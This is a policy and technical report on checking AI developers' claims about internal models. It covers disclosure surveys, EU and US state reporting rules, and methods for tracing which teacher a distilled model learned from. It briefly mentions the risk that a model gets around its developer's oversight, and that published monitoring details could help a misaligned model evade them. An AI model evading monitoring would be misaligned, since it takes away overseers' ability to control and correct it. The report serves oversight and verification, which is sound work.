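If one developer has four internal models and mentions three in public, while another has ten and mentions none, a list built from public sources would show three models for the first and none for the second. A regulator that treated the longer list as a sign of concealment would punish the more open company and give both a reason to say less.

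Each way of learning about models is more likely to reveal some than others. Developers have good reason to publish a model's proof of a famous conjecture, since it is impressive and mathematicians can check it. They have much less to announce about a model used mainly to write code or training data for the company itself. The list therefore probably overrepresents models that do mathematics.

Developers decide whether and when to publish safety disclosures. OpenAI celebrated its May result two months before it described the same model's misbehaviour. An incident is most likely to become public if it affects someone outside the developer, as the July break-in did. If the models had damaged only OpenAI's own systems, no other company could have reported it.

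Leaks require a mistake or a person willing to talk. Axios had more than two dozen sources at two large companies that journalists follow closely. A small company that gives only ten people access to a model is less likely to have such a source. A government that trains a model for its own use can make talking about it a crime.

The verifier should therefore write "unknown" on the list, not "none", for a developer that has disclosed nothing. It could then ask the same questions of every developer under the agreement, including those that have never mentioned an internal model.

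## What developers disclose to the public and to regulators

Asking every developer the same questions is worthwhile only if a test could contradict their answers. Nikolić estimates that Claude Opus 4.6 has at least 433 billion parameters, but Anthropic does not publish the model's size, so there is no declared figure to check. If Anthropic had declared 200 billion, the estimate would justify an inquiry. Kuditipudi and colleagues could show that the documentation of pythia-2.8b-deduped was wrong only because its developers had stated which dataset they used.

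A verifier can compare a model's estimated size with a legal limit instead of a declared figure. If an agreement capped models at 300 billion parameters, a reliable minimum estimate of 433 billion would reveal a violation even if the developer had declared nothing. But most of the caps that researchers have proposed limit training compute, and a verifier needs the developer's own count of training tokens to check those.

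Declared figures also have to be precise, because the tests are coarse. Li's method has a threefold margin of error, so if it estimated a model's size at 300 billion parameters, any declared size from 100 to 900 billion would be consistent with the result. A developer that declared half the true size would probably pass.

### Public disclosure since 2023

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is an annual scorecard by researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities. A company earns a point for each of 100 kinds of information it discloses about its flagship model and its practices. The average score was 37 for the ten companies in the 2023 edition and 58 for the fourteen in the 2024 edition. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on their flagship models as of May 2025, and the average fell to about 41.

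Part of that fall comes from changes in the index. Only 9 of the 100 indicators are the same as in 2024, 55 are new, and the researchers made several of the others stricter. Companies that write their own reports also tend to score higher, and only 7 of the 23 companies that the researchers approached in 2025 did so, down from 14 of 19 in 2024. The researchers compiled reports on six more companies in 2025 from public sources.

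Some of the decline in disclosure is real, though. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, said in 2024 that training its model took 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, but gave no figure in 2025. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and Google released the documentation for Gemini 2.5 very late.

Four of the index's subject areas matter for forensics. The table below averages Wan and colleagues' company scores separately for the five open-weight developers (AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM and Meta) and the eight closed ones (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI, Writer and xAI). IBM and Writer, which sells models to businesses, disclose far more than the rest, so the table also gives each group's average without them.

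| Subject (number of indicators) | Open-weight | Open-weight without IBM | Closed | Closed without Writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the training data came from (12) | 52% | 40% | 18% | 12% |
| Size and make-up of the data (5) | 32% | 15% | 5% | 0% |
| Compute, energy and hardware (9) | 40% | 25% | 17% | 5% |
| The model itself, including its size and any teacher (4) | 80% | 75% | 13% | 4% |

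Only IBM and Writer published the compute of their final training run. Outsiders can roughly estimate it as 6*ND* (six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens) for models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, which published both their weights and the size of their training data. AI21 Labs released its weights but not the size of its data. Every closed developer except Writer withheld both the parameter count and the data size. Wan and colleagues add that the models with the highest estimated compute have the most secretive developers, and those are the models most likely to exceed a cap.

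A broader sample gives a similar result. *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's annual AI Index, uses the research group Epoch AI's hand-selected database of notable models as of 12 February 2026. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and only four with open-source training code. In 2020 the two groups were about equal. The largest reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, but this probably understates how much models have grown, because frontier companies stopped reporting. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published the parameter count, dataset size or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive models. OpenAI did publish some pretraining figures in November 2026, after both surveys.

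Neither survey measures disclosure about internal models. Wan and colleagues left out developers that had not released a model in 2025 and scored each of the others on one model already available. IBM's score of 95, the highest in the index's history, therefore doesn't show how much IBM discloses about models it has not released.

### Outside estimates of compute

Charts of training compute include closed models because Epoch AI estimates the figures that developers don't disclose. Where possible, Epoch estimates compute from the number of parameters and the amount of data, or from the number of chips and the length of training. If a developer reports none of these, Epoch infers compute by comparing the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. At one count, Epoch had used these methods to identify 33 publicly disclosed models that took at least 10<sup>25</sup>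 FLOP to train.

The estimates are useful for following the industry, but those based on benchmarks are a poor substitute for a declaration. They assume that a developer gets the usual performance from a given amount of compute, so they would overstate the compute used by a developer that is unusually efficient or that distilled its model from a stronger teacher. An unreleased model may have no benchmark results.

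Developers also disclose little about hardware. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* found no information on the chips used for at least 40% of top models. It also reports that Epoch's database lists training hardware for only 38% of closed models. Some of those entries don't come from the developers, so the share of closed models whose developers disclose training hardware is even lower.

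### Why developers withhold the figures

Wan and colleagues attribute secrecy about training data partly to copyright lawsuits. Anthropic settled one of these, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion, and a published list of data sources would help future plaintiffs. Litigation is a good explanation for secrecy about data sources but a weaker one for secrecy about parameter counts and FLOP totals, which raise no copyright issue.

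Competition seems to explain those figures better. Companies that invest heavily in computing may see it as their main advantage over rivals and prefer not to reveal how they use it. IBM and Writer have less to lose by disclosing this. IBM put the total cost of one of its models at $10 million, and Writer gave $7–8 million, both small sums for frontier developers. They also sell mainly to businesses, which take on some of the risk of the models they buy, so these customers have reason to ask how the models were made.

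Anthropic and Google have cited security as a reason for withholding some information. But both are among the eight companies that earn the index's point for publishing enough about how they protect their weights from theft. If those details are safe to publish, it's hard to see how a token count would help a thief. The security argument is more persuasive for detailed descriptions of safeguards, which an attacker could study for weaknesses.

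These pressures affect the whole industry, yet IBM earned all 34 points for information about data, compute and other inputs, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. Wan and colleagues conclude that disclosure depends a great deal on how highly a company values transparency. Some companies may fail to disclose information simply through neglect. After the researchers sent out draft scores, companies clarified or added enough information to raise the average by nearly ten points. One company declined to take part because its staff were too busy.

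A developer concerned about competition and litigation mainly wants to keep information from rivals and plaintiffs, so it might give a regulator figures that it would not publish.

### What developers must report to regulators

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the main laws on frontier AI in Europe and the United States as of January 2026. Three of these laws impose duties that can apply to internal models.

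| Law | Dates | What regulators receive about a purely internal model | Deadline for reporting serious incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025; penalties since 2 August 2026 | The company's general safety framework; further documents on request, if the Act applies | 2 to 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025; in force since 1 January 2026 | Quarterly summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | 15 days |
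| New York's RAISE Act | Signed December 2025; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Quarterly summaries, as in California | 72 hours |

In both states the deadline shrinks to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

#### The European Union

Whether the EU's AI Act covers purely internal models is open to interpretation. Under Article 2, the Act applies to general-purpose models that a provider places on the market, which seems to exclude models that never leave the company. But Article 3(11) counts supplying an AI system "for own use" as putting it into service, and Recital 97 treats a model as placed on the market once its provider has built it into a system that is put into service. Because staff normally use a model through a system that connects it to code and other tools, Kwon and Casper expect the Act to cover most internally deployed models.

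Recital 97 also weakens this reading with an exception: the duties should not apply to a model used for purely internal processes that are not essential for offering a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could argue that an AI research assistant used only by its own staff qualifies. A regulator could reply that the assistant is essential because it helps build the company's next product. Article 2(6) separately exempts systems made and used solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper doubt that this covers using a model to speed up commercial development.

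Where the EU AI Act applies, Article 53 and Annex XI require providers to document information that forensic verification needs, including the number of parameters, the training compute, and the origin and amount of the training data. The EU's AI Office, which enforces these rules, can request this documentation. A verifier who had it and the model's weights could count the parameters and check whether the declared figures are consistent with the declared compute.

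Under the Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, a developer submits a detailed report on each model that poses systemic risk, but only when it places the model on the market. The report includes evaluation results and an account of how the developer uses the model to build other models. For a model that the developer keeps internal, regulators would mainly receive a high-level description of the company's safety procedures, according to Kwon and Casper. By late 2025, seven of the 13 companies in the transparency index had fully signed the Code, xAI had signed part of it, and Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not signed.

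#### California and New York

Both state laws explicitly require large frontier developers to publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Developers must also send regulators confidential summaries of their risk assessments every quarter, under section 22757.12(d) of California's SB 53 and section 1422 of New York's RAISE Act. The New York law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state.

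A summary of a risk assessment need not include the model's parameter count, number of training tokens or total training compute, so a company could comply fully with either provision without giving a forensic examiner anything to test. The public reports that both laws require for new models could contain more, but a developer must publish one only when it makes the model available to someone else.

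The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, would go further by letting the Department of Energy demand code, training data and model weights, which are almost everything a forensic examiner could want. The bill would ban developers from deploying a model without complying, but it defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper find nothing in the bill that could force compliance for a model that stays inside the company.

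### Three gaps in the rules for internal models

Kwon and Casper group the weaknesses of these laws into unclear scope, assessments tied to fixed moments, and regulators' lack of independent information.

Both state laws that name internal use require a developer to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively internally", but neither defines the phrase. It could refer to how many staff use the model, how long they use it or how heavily the company relies on the results. Kwon and Casper suggest that a law could instead apply based on what a model does, such as important work or work with access to sensitive systems. This would target the right uses but would be hard to check from outside. A threshold for the total compute used to run the model would be easier to verify, though it might cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones.

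Timing disclosures is difficult because internal models can change without a release. In Kwon and Casper's example, a company assesses a model in January, then fine-tunes it and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the model may be much more capable, but each step was small enough for the company to regard it as immaterial. The Code of Practice calls for new assessments after material changes, which suits such a model better than a fixed calendar, but the provider decides which changes are material.

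Continuous changes to a model would also complicate a forensic test. If a developer hands over the March version with documentation from January, differences between the weights and the documentation could come from ordinary fine-tuning or from a false declaration. The verifier would need a date and a version for each declared figure, and the quarterly summaries required by the laws don't have to include either.

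Regulators' lack of information is the most important gap for completeness. A released model attracts users, journalists and outside researchers, whatever its developer reports, but an internal model may leave no public evidence. Kwon and Casper describe the result as circular, because a regulator needs to know about a model to show that the law covers it, but may have no power to demand that information until it has shown this. Even when a regulator can request documents, it needs to know what to request.

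Fewer outsiders know about a developer's unreleased models than about the developer itself. Any regulator knows that OpenAI and Anthropic exist, and New York will also require large developers to register and to renew the registration every two years. But the registration does not list models, so a company with six internal models could file the same form as a company with none. Incident reports reveal a model only after something has gone wrong. SB 53's protection for employees who report concerns covers only those responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and the RAISE Act has no equivalent protection.

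### A proposed list of disclosures

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, address what a report on internal models should contain. They use a wider definition than most other writers. For them, an internally deployed model is any model that does work shaping the developer's own research or infrastructure, even if customers can use it as well. A model such as GPT-6 Astra could therefore stay in the reports after its release. They propose four categories of disclosure:

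- **Capabilities:** how internal models are related to public ones (as fine-tuned or distilled versions, for example), how their abilities differ, how they score on a few benchmarks of AI research, and what share of the company's internal computing for running models they take up.
- **Usage:** which tasks the models do, how long they work without human direction, and what proportion of the changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
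- **Safety mitigations:** how the company monitors and restricts the models, how it has tried to defeat its own safeguards, and how the models score on tests for misaligned behaviour.
- **Governance:** which uses the company forbids, who has access, which kinds of behaviour it watches for, and how it revises its rules.

Disclosure in each category carries risks. Describing how a model is related to others could alert competitors to a new pre-training run long before release. If a company revealed that it was moving much of its computing to internal research, its rivals might hurry to do the same. Reports on usage could give away valuable methods or draw criticism of how little humans supervise the models. Details of the monitoring could help an attacker, or a misaligned model, evade it.

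A company that must disclose its failings in a governance report may stop looking for them. It could also use a competitor's weaker practices as an excuse not to improve its own.

Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks by publishing summaries, delaying sensitive details, and giving the full account only to regulators or trusted auditors. They accept that confidentiality won't protect a company from a regulator that finds its practices inadequate. They recommend a report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's internal use changes significantly. A separate periodic report would cover more than a section in each released model's documentation, because some internal work isn't directly connected to any release.

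Their list serves a different purpose from forensic verification, and it omits parameter count, number of training tokens and total training compute. The most useful item for a verifier is the relationship between internal and public models. If a developer declared that an internal model was a fine-tuned version of a public one, a verifier with both sets of weights could compare their spectra.

Charnock and colleagues also considered asking how many internal deployments a company has at any one time, but gave this question lower priority. That is reasonable if the aim is to judge whether internal use is safe. A verifier checking completeness would probably give the number high priority, because a single hidden model could make it false. Reporting it would also take little work, since Charnock and colleagues expect developers to compile an inventory of their internal models anyway.

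Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders would find all these reports hard to check. They argue that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because regulators could later use the written record against them. This is plausible when the truth would merely embarrass the company. A developer that had broken a cap on training would have a much stronger reason to lie, because an honest report would reveal the violation. Even a false report would give the verifier a dated statement to compare with later evidence.

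## Identifying the teacher of a distilled model

A verifier can sometimes test a developer's claim that one of its models was distilled from another. The evidence has to come from how the two models write. Comparing their weights won't help, because distillation doesn't copy weights from one model to the other.

Developers commonly distil language models through supervised fine-tuning. They send prompts to the teacher, collect its answers, and adjust the student's weights to make those answers more probable. The student learns both how to solve the problems and how the teacher phrases its solutions. In *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) show four models' answers to an arithmetic problem about wilted flowers in 18 vases. All four reached the correct answer, 144. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B put its solution under numbered step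 headings, while Alibaba's Qwen3-8B kept writing "let me". OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B dropped subjects and articles, as in "Thus answer", and Google's Gemma-3-27B began by defining symbols.

To find a teacher, a verifier compares the student with a candidate pool, the set of models that might have taught it, and looks for the best match. This works only if the true teacher is in the pool and the verifier can obtain its answers.

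### Earlier methods

The most obvious ways of matching a student model to its teacher don't work. For *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on the outputs of five open-weight teachers for tasks including summarising articles and answering questions. A teacher does not necessarily assign especially high probabilities to its own student's writing. Google's Gemma 2, for example, gave low probabilities to its student's film-review summaries. Measuring how similar the student's and teachers' texts were in wording or meaning identified the teacher barely better than guessing.

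Grammar was more useful for identifying the teacher. Wadhwa and colleagues labelled each word by its part of speech (noun, verb and so on) and took the 50 most common sequences of four labels, called part-of-speech templates. They trained a simple classifier to tell the teachers apart by these templates, then applied it to the students' texts. Its accuracy ranged from 51% to 71% across seven datasets, compared with 20% for guessing. The classifier always selects one of the candidates, even when none fits well.

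Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, use a student image classifier's weights to generate artificial pictures that the student classifies with confidence. They then show the same pictures to each candidate teacher and pick the one whose answers are closest to the student's. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the method improved accuracy by 71.2% over the best alternative. They also tested the method on image generators, but not on language models.

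### Comparing the student with an earlier checkpoint

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, measure what changed when the student was fine-tuned. Their test compares the student with a reference, ideally the checkpoint from just before the distillation. It has four steps:

1. Choose about 200 prompts from a public collection. They need not be the prompts that the developer used.
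2. Send every prompt to every candidate teacher and keep the first 2,048 tokens of each answer, so that differences in length don't decide the result.
3. Calculate how well the student predicts each answer, and how well the reference predicts the same answer.
4. Subtract one from the other, average over the prompts, and pick the candidate with the highest average.

The score for one answer is

*f* = ℓ<sub>R</sub>(*x*, *y*) − ℓ<sub>S</sub>(*x*, *y*)

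where *x* is the prompt, *y* is the candidate's answer, and ℓ is the log-perplexity, a model's average error in predicting the next token of a text. Lower log-perplexity means better prediction. The subscripts R and S stand for the reference and the student, so a high score means that the student has become much better at predicting this candidate's writing.

Suppose a verifier has three candidates, X, Y and Z, and obtains these averages:

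| Candidate | Reference's error | Student's error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.30 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Y | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Z | 1.25 | 1.10 | 0.15 |

The student predicts Y's answers best, but the reference already predicted them well, probably because Y's writing is plain and regular. The student improved most on X's answers, so the test identifies X as the teacher.

#### Students with a known teacher

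To test the method on students whose teacher they knew, Rawat and colleagues fine-tuned four small models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters. The teachers were GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, and each student trained on about 1,000 answers to maths and reasoning questions. Of the 24 students, the researchers kept the 19 that had improved at maths. They added Gemma-3-27B as a fourth candidate teacher, although it had taught none of the students.

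The method identified the right teacher for all 19 students. Without the reference, picking the candidate whose answers the student predicted best was right for only two of the seven students of Llama and none of the other twelve. The method also did not depend on guessing the developer's prompts. The researchers tested each student with questions from a collection it had not trained on, and the method was still right for all 19 when they used programming questions instead of maths.

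The trace also appears early in training. Rawat and colleagues saved a copy of one student after every 16 training examples and repeated the test on each copy. After 32 examples, the test picked the right teacher for each of the three teachers. A developer would therefore find it hard to avoid leaving a trace by distilling on only a few examples, at least if no further training follows.

Changing the teacher's style is a better way to hide it. In another experiment, the researchers gave Llama-3.3-70B detailed instructions that changed how it wrote out solutions, and trained four students on the results. A verifier who didn't know the instructions identified the teacher for only two of the four. The researchers then showed each candidate teacher a few of the student's answers before asking it the test questions, so that it would imitate the student's style. This raised the number identified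 to three. Four students are too few to estimate an error rate, but the drop shows that a developer could weaken the test just by adding style instructions to the teacher's prompt.

#### Models already in use

The researchers also tested seven public models with a documented teacher. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had distilled six of them from its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and other researchers had trained the seventh, s1.1-32B, on answers from R1. The method picked R1 from a pool of ten candidates for all seven models with both sets of prompts, although the verifier did not know the developers' prompts or how they had filtered the answers. The verifier did have the full reasoning that R1 writes out before its final answer, and the test failed without it.

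The pool also included Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's o1, which return only text. The test needs token likelihoods only from the student and the reference, so a verifier can include any candidate it can query.

Rawat and colleagues also applied the method to QwQ-32B, an Alibaba reasoning model whose teachers are not public. They used an earlier preview of the model as the reference, and R1 ranked highest with both sets of prompts. The release dates are consistent with this result, because R1 came out in January 2025, between the preview in November 2024 and the final model in March 2025. The researchers call such results preliminary because QwQ-32B's training may have involved several teachers or stages.

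#### From the best match to a finding

One candidate in the pool will always match best, even if the student had no teacher. Rawat and colleagues therefore claim distillation only if the best candidate beats the runner-up by a minimum margin. In the example above, the margin is 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25. They set the minimum using other models whose teachers are known. They also require both sets of prompts to point to the same teacher.

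When the true teacher was among the candidates, 13 of the 19 students passed this stricter test. These were all twelve students of GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-8B, which write out long reasoning, and one of the seven students of Llama-3.3-70B, which does not. Six of the seven public models passed. The exception was s1.1-32B, whose margin on one set of prompts was 0.105, below the threshold of 0.176. A student that misses the threshold may therefore still have learned from one of the candidates.

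The result also depends on the reference model. One student was distilled from GPT-OSS-120B, starting from a version of Llama 3.2 that Meta had fine-tuned to follow instructions. A similarly fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1, the previous generation, was as good a reference as the model the student started from. The method picked the wrong teacher when the references had only been pre-trained. A verifier should therefore ask for a checkpoint that had the same kinds of training as the student, apart from the distillation.

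Some teachers' outputs also have distinctive features that a verifier can look for directly. OpenAI's o1 and o3 use unusually many characters outside ASCII, the basic set of 128 letters, digits and signs. Rawat and colleagues replaced these characters in o1's answers with codes and measured how much each model's score fell. Scores fell by 0.057 to 0.073 for four students they had trained on o1's answers, and by at most 0.037 for nine models that had probably not learned from o1. The researchers regard this as a clue rather than proof. A developer could remove this clue by replacing the characters before training.

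### Finding the teacher from text alone

Many developers continue training a model after distilling it, and a verifier may not have an earlier checkpoint or any token likelihoods. For this situation, Jang and colleagues designed SCOUT, a method that needs only the text that the student and the candidate teachers produce now.

SCOUT builds on the part-of-speech templates of Wadhwa and colleagues. It labels the words in the first 2,000 characters of each answer by part of speech and counts all sequences of three to five labels. A candidate's profile is the average of its counts over all the prompts. SCOUT then discards the 15% of sequences whose frequency varies least between candidates, because they are little help in identifying who wrote a text. It measures the distance δ between each of the student's answers and each profile, where 0 means the remaining sequences occur in the same proportions.

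Some candidates write so conventionally that almost every model is close to them. SCOUT corrects for this by measuring how close the other candidates are:

*Z*(*S*, *T*) = average over prompts of [δ<sub>*i*</sub>(*S*, *T*) − μ<sub>*i*</sub>(*T*)] / σ(*T*)

Here δ<sub>*i*</sub>(*S*, *T*) is the distance from student *S*'s answer to prompt *i* to the profile of candidate *T*, μ<sub>*i*</sub>(*T*) is the average distance from the other candidates' answers to the same profile, and σ(*T*) is the standard deviation of those candidates' distances over all prompts. The candidate with the lowest *Z* is the best match. Suppose the student's average distance is 0.30 from X and 0.25 from Y. If the other candidates' distances from X average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.10, *Z* for X is −2. If their distances from Y average 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.05, *Z* for Y is −1. SCOUT therefore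 picks X, although the student's answers are closer to Y's profile.

#### Twelve descendants of DeepSeek-R1

Jang and colleagues tested SCOUT on twelve public models that various groups had built from two of DeepSeek's distilled models. Ten had since gone through reinforcement learning or similar training without any new answers from R1, and the other two had been trained on more R1 text. They also ran the older methods on the same models. The table gives the number of models, out of twelve, for which each method picked R1 from ten candidates. Each cell has two results, one for each set of prompts.

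| Method | Maths prompts | Conversation prompts |
|---|---|---|
| SCOUT | 12 and 12 | 12 and 12 |
| Rawat and colleagues, checkpoint from before distillation | 12 and 12 | 0 and 4 |
| Rawat and colleagues, checkpoint from after distillation | 3 and 3 | 2 and 2 |
| Wadhwa and colleagues | 9 and 9 | 1 and 1 |

SCOUT also picked R1 for the two distilled models from which the twelve descend. For the two base models that DeepSeek had distilled R1 into, it correctly picked other candidates. With only five maths prompts, it was right for an average of 10.7 of the twelve descendants.

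If the reference checkpoint has already learned from R1, as the later checkpoint had, subtracting its error removes most of the evidence. A developer who supplied such a checkpoint, by mistake or on purpose, could therefore hide the teacher. SCOUT avoids this risk because it uses no checkpoint.

The twelve correct answers out of twelve are weaker evidence than twelve independent tests would be, because all the descendants have the same teacher and come from just two distilled models. The results with conversation prompts also depend on how many common sequences SCOUT discards. With one set of these prompts, the number of correct answers fell to one of twelve when SCOUT discarded either none or 25%, instead of 15%. The maths results stayed at twelve for every setting the researchers tried. The researchers who developed SCOUT also ran the competing methods, so an independent comparison would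 be useful.

Jang and colleagues covered more teachers, following thirteen public models with five different teachers through successive stages of training. At every stage after distillation, the model's writing was closer to its teacher's, relative to the other candidates', than it had been before distillation. This supports the claim that reinforcement learning leaves the trace in place, although the researchers knew each teacher in advance and weren't trying to identify it.

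They also trained their own small students, using the same three teachers as Rawat's team, and required the best match to clear a threshold. When the true teacher was in the pool, SCOUT identified it for 18 of 19 students trained on maths and 15 of 19 trained on conversation. When they ran the method by Rawat and colleagues, it identified the teacher for 11 and 13 students, respectively.

#### Close relatives in the pool

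SCOUT has difficulty telling a teacher from models that resemble it. Jang and colleagues tested each of the seven public models with R1 as their documented teacher against a pool of ten candidates, and SCOUT picked R1 for all seven. When the researchers added the other six models to each pool, SCOUT picked R1 for only one. The method that uses an earlier checkpoint still picked R1 for six.

This matters if a developer has several related internal models. SCOUT might point the verifier to the right family without showing which model was the teacher. To identify the teacher, the verifier would probably also need token likelihoods and an earlier checkpoint.

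#### Fine-tuning on a second teacher

Supervised fine-tuning on another model's answers can hide a student's original teacher. In each of 36 experiments, Jang and colleagues took a student of one teacher and fine-tuned it on 800 answers from a different one. SCOUT picked the second teacher in 16 experiments after 40 answers, and in all 36 after 200. When they continued with answers from the original teacher instead, SCOUT never switched.

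To check whether the original teacher was still identifiable, they removed the second teacher from the pool and ran SCOUT again in 18 similar experiments with 1,000 answers from the second teacher. SCOUT picked the original teacher in six cases, no better than guessing among the three remaining candidates. The method that uses an earlier checkpoint did not solve the problem. With both teachers in the pool, it picked the second teacher in 14 of the 18 cases.

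A developer could therefore hide a secret teacher by finishing the training with a few hundred answers from a public model. But if the secret teacher is much better than any public model, the student might lose some of the ability the developer wanted to transfer. When the second teacher's students were weaker at maths than the first teacher's, switching to the second teacher reduced median accuracy by 10.5 and 13.6 percentage points on two maths tests.

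### Assumptions of the tests

Rawat and colleagues assume that the student had at most one teacher in the pool, that it learned by supervised fine-tuning, and that this was the last stage of its training. SCOUT relaxes the last assumption, as the twelve descendants show. Neither method has been tested thoroughly on students with several teachers. Jang and colleagues examined Dream-7B, whose fine-tuning data included answers from both OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found that its writing had moved closer to that of both models. This result is encouraging, but Jang and colleagues already knew which two teachers to look for.

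One model may write a text and another rephrase it before the student sees it, and Rawat and colleagues don't know which of the two their method would pick. A teacher could also write nothing and only grade the student's own answers during reinforcement learning. These experiments don't show whether that would leave a recognisable style in the student.

The results also do not extend to pre-training. In the earlier example of a developer with six models, the undeclared model E wrote a third of the text used to train model A from scratch. The experiments here instead used models that could already write and fine-tuned them, often on only about 1,000 answers. A's only checkpoint without E's influence is the random weights it started from. A verifier who failed to find E in this way would have learned very little about whether A was trained on E's text.

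Even a clear match doesn't show how the student learned from the teacher. The student's developer may have queried the teacher directly, downloaded a dataset that someone else made with it, or used text from a third model that had learned from the teacher. A verifier should therefore report that the student's training probably included text like the candidate's, and look for other evidence of where that text came from.

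### Access needed for each method

| Method | From the student | From an earlier checkpoint | From each candidate teacher | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech templates (Wadhwa and colleagues) | Text | Nothing | Text | Language models |
| Detection from student weights (Shi and colleagues) | Weights | Nothing | Answers to chosen inputs | Image models |
| Reference-based detection (Rawat and colleagues) | Token likelihoods | Token likelihoods | Text, including any reasoning | Language models |
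| SCOUT (Jang and colleagues) | Text | Nothing | Text | Language models |

None of these methods requires the teacher's weights. A developer that declared a public model to be distilled from an internal one could keep the internal model on its own servers and run a few hundred of the verifier's prompts through it. The verifier would need some assurance that the declared teacher had produced the answers, and that the developer had not instructed it to change its style.

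## Inferring a teacher that was never released

If a developer trains a student on a teacher it never released, the verifier can't put that teacher in the candidate pool. A good test should then return no match. If it matches the student to a public model instead, the verifier may accuse the developer of copying a competitor and stop looking for the unreleased model.

### Trials with the teacher removed

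Rawat and colleagues and Jang and colleagues each simulated an unreleased teacher by removing the true teacher from the pool of candidates and rerunning their tests. Each team tested 19 small students against the three remaining candidates, none of which had taught the student. They counted a false detection when the test identified the same wrong candidate with both sets of prompts, by more than the minimum margin.

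The error rate depends on which students the researchers use to set that margin. Rawat and colleagues had no false detections when they included other students of the same teacher, but five when they left out all of that teacher's students. Four of the five were among the six students of GPT-OSS-120B, and one was among the six students of Qwen3-8B.

The second result is closer to a verifier's situation, because a verifier would have no known students of an unreleased teacher to calibrate on. Rawat and colleagues found that the strength of the trace depends far more on the teacher than on the student. Llama-3.3-70B leaves a faint trace, so including its students in the calibration lowers the threshold, and a low threshold lets wrong candidates pass when the real teacher leaves strong traces. They call this explanation suggestive because they had only three teachers.

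The table shows false detections out of 19 students.

| Method | Maths, teacher in calibration | Maths, teacher new | Conversation, teacher in calibration | Conversation, teacher new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference-based detection, run by Rawat and colleagues | 0 | 5 | Not run | Not run |
| Reference-based detection, run by Jang and colleagues | 3 | 10 | 5 | 12 |
| Part-of-speech templates, run by Jang and colleagues | 11 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
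| SCOUT, run by Jang and colleagues | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

SCOUT has the best record, although its designers ran the comparison. It made no errors in 19 trials, but even if the trials were independent, that would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 15%. They are not fully independent, because the students share four base models and three teachers. With a new teacher, SCOUT's correct decisions on single sets of maths prompts also fell from 74 to 58 out of 76, although it never accepted the same wrong candidate on both sets.

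Thresholds set on laboratory students also work poorly on public models. Rawat and colleagues found that one threshold gave the right decision in 65 of 76 trials on their own students, but in only 15 of 28 on the seven public models taught by DeepSeek-R1. Recalibrating on the public models raised this to 26 of 28, and removing R1 from the pool produced no false detections. But each recalibrated threshold was based on six other students of R1, and a verifier would not have such students for a hidden teacher.

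### What an abstention means

According to Jang and colleagues, an abstention means only that the current evidence supports none of the candidate teachers. The teacher may be missing from the pool, or later training may have hidden its traces. An abstention therefore doesn't prove that a model had no teacher, though a developer might present it that way.

The second possibility can arise quickly. In 18 experiments, Jang and colleagues fine-tuned students on a second teacher and then removed that teacher from the pool. SCOUT still found the first teacher in all 18 after 20 answers and in 15 after 50, but by the end it did no better than guessing.

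Both tests also abstain when two candidates match equally well, because they compare the best candidate with the runner-up. Suppose reference-based detection scores three candidates at 0.40, 0.38 and 0.05. The margin of 0.02 is too small for a finding. Scores of 0.06, 0.05 and 0.04 also lead to an abstention, with a margin of 0.01. But in the first case the student has moved a long way towards two models, perhaps because the student and both models learned from the same hidden teacher. A verifier should therefore check the scores behind an abstention.

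There is also a limit that no improvement in text-only tests can remove. Let *P*<sub>1</sub> be the probability distribution of a model's answers if it had a hidden teacher, and *P*<sub>2</sub> the distribution if it did not. Jang and colleagues prove that

balanced accuracy ≤ (1 + TV(*P*<sub>1</sub>, *P*<sub>2</sub>)) / 2

Balanced accuracy is the average of a test's success rates in the two cases. Total variation distance (TV) runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. No test that uses only the answers can have a balanced accuracy above (1 + TV)/2, which is 60% when TV is 0.2. The formula doesn't give the value of TV for a particular model, and it doesn't apply to tests that also use weights or earlier checkpoints.

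### Teachers with hidden reasoning

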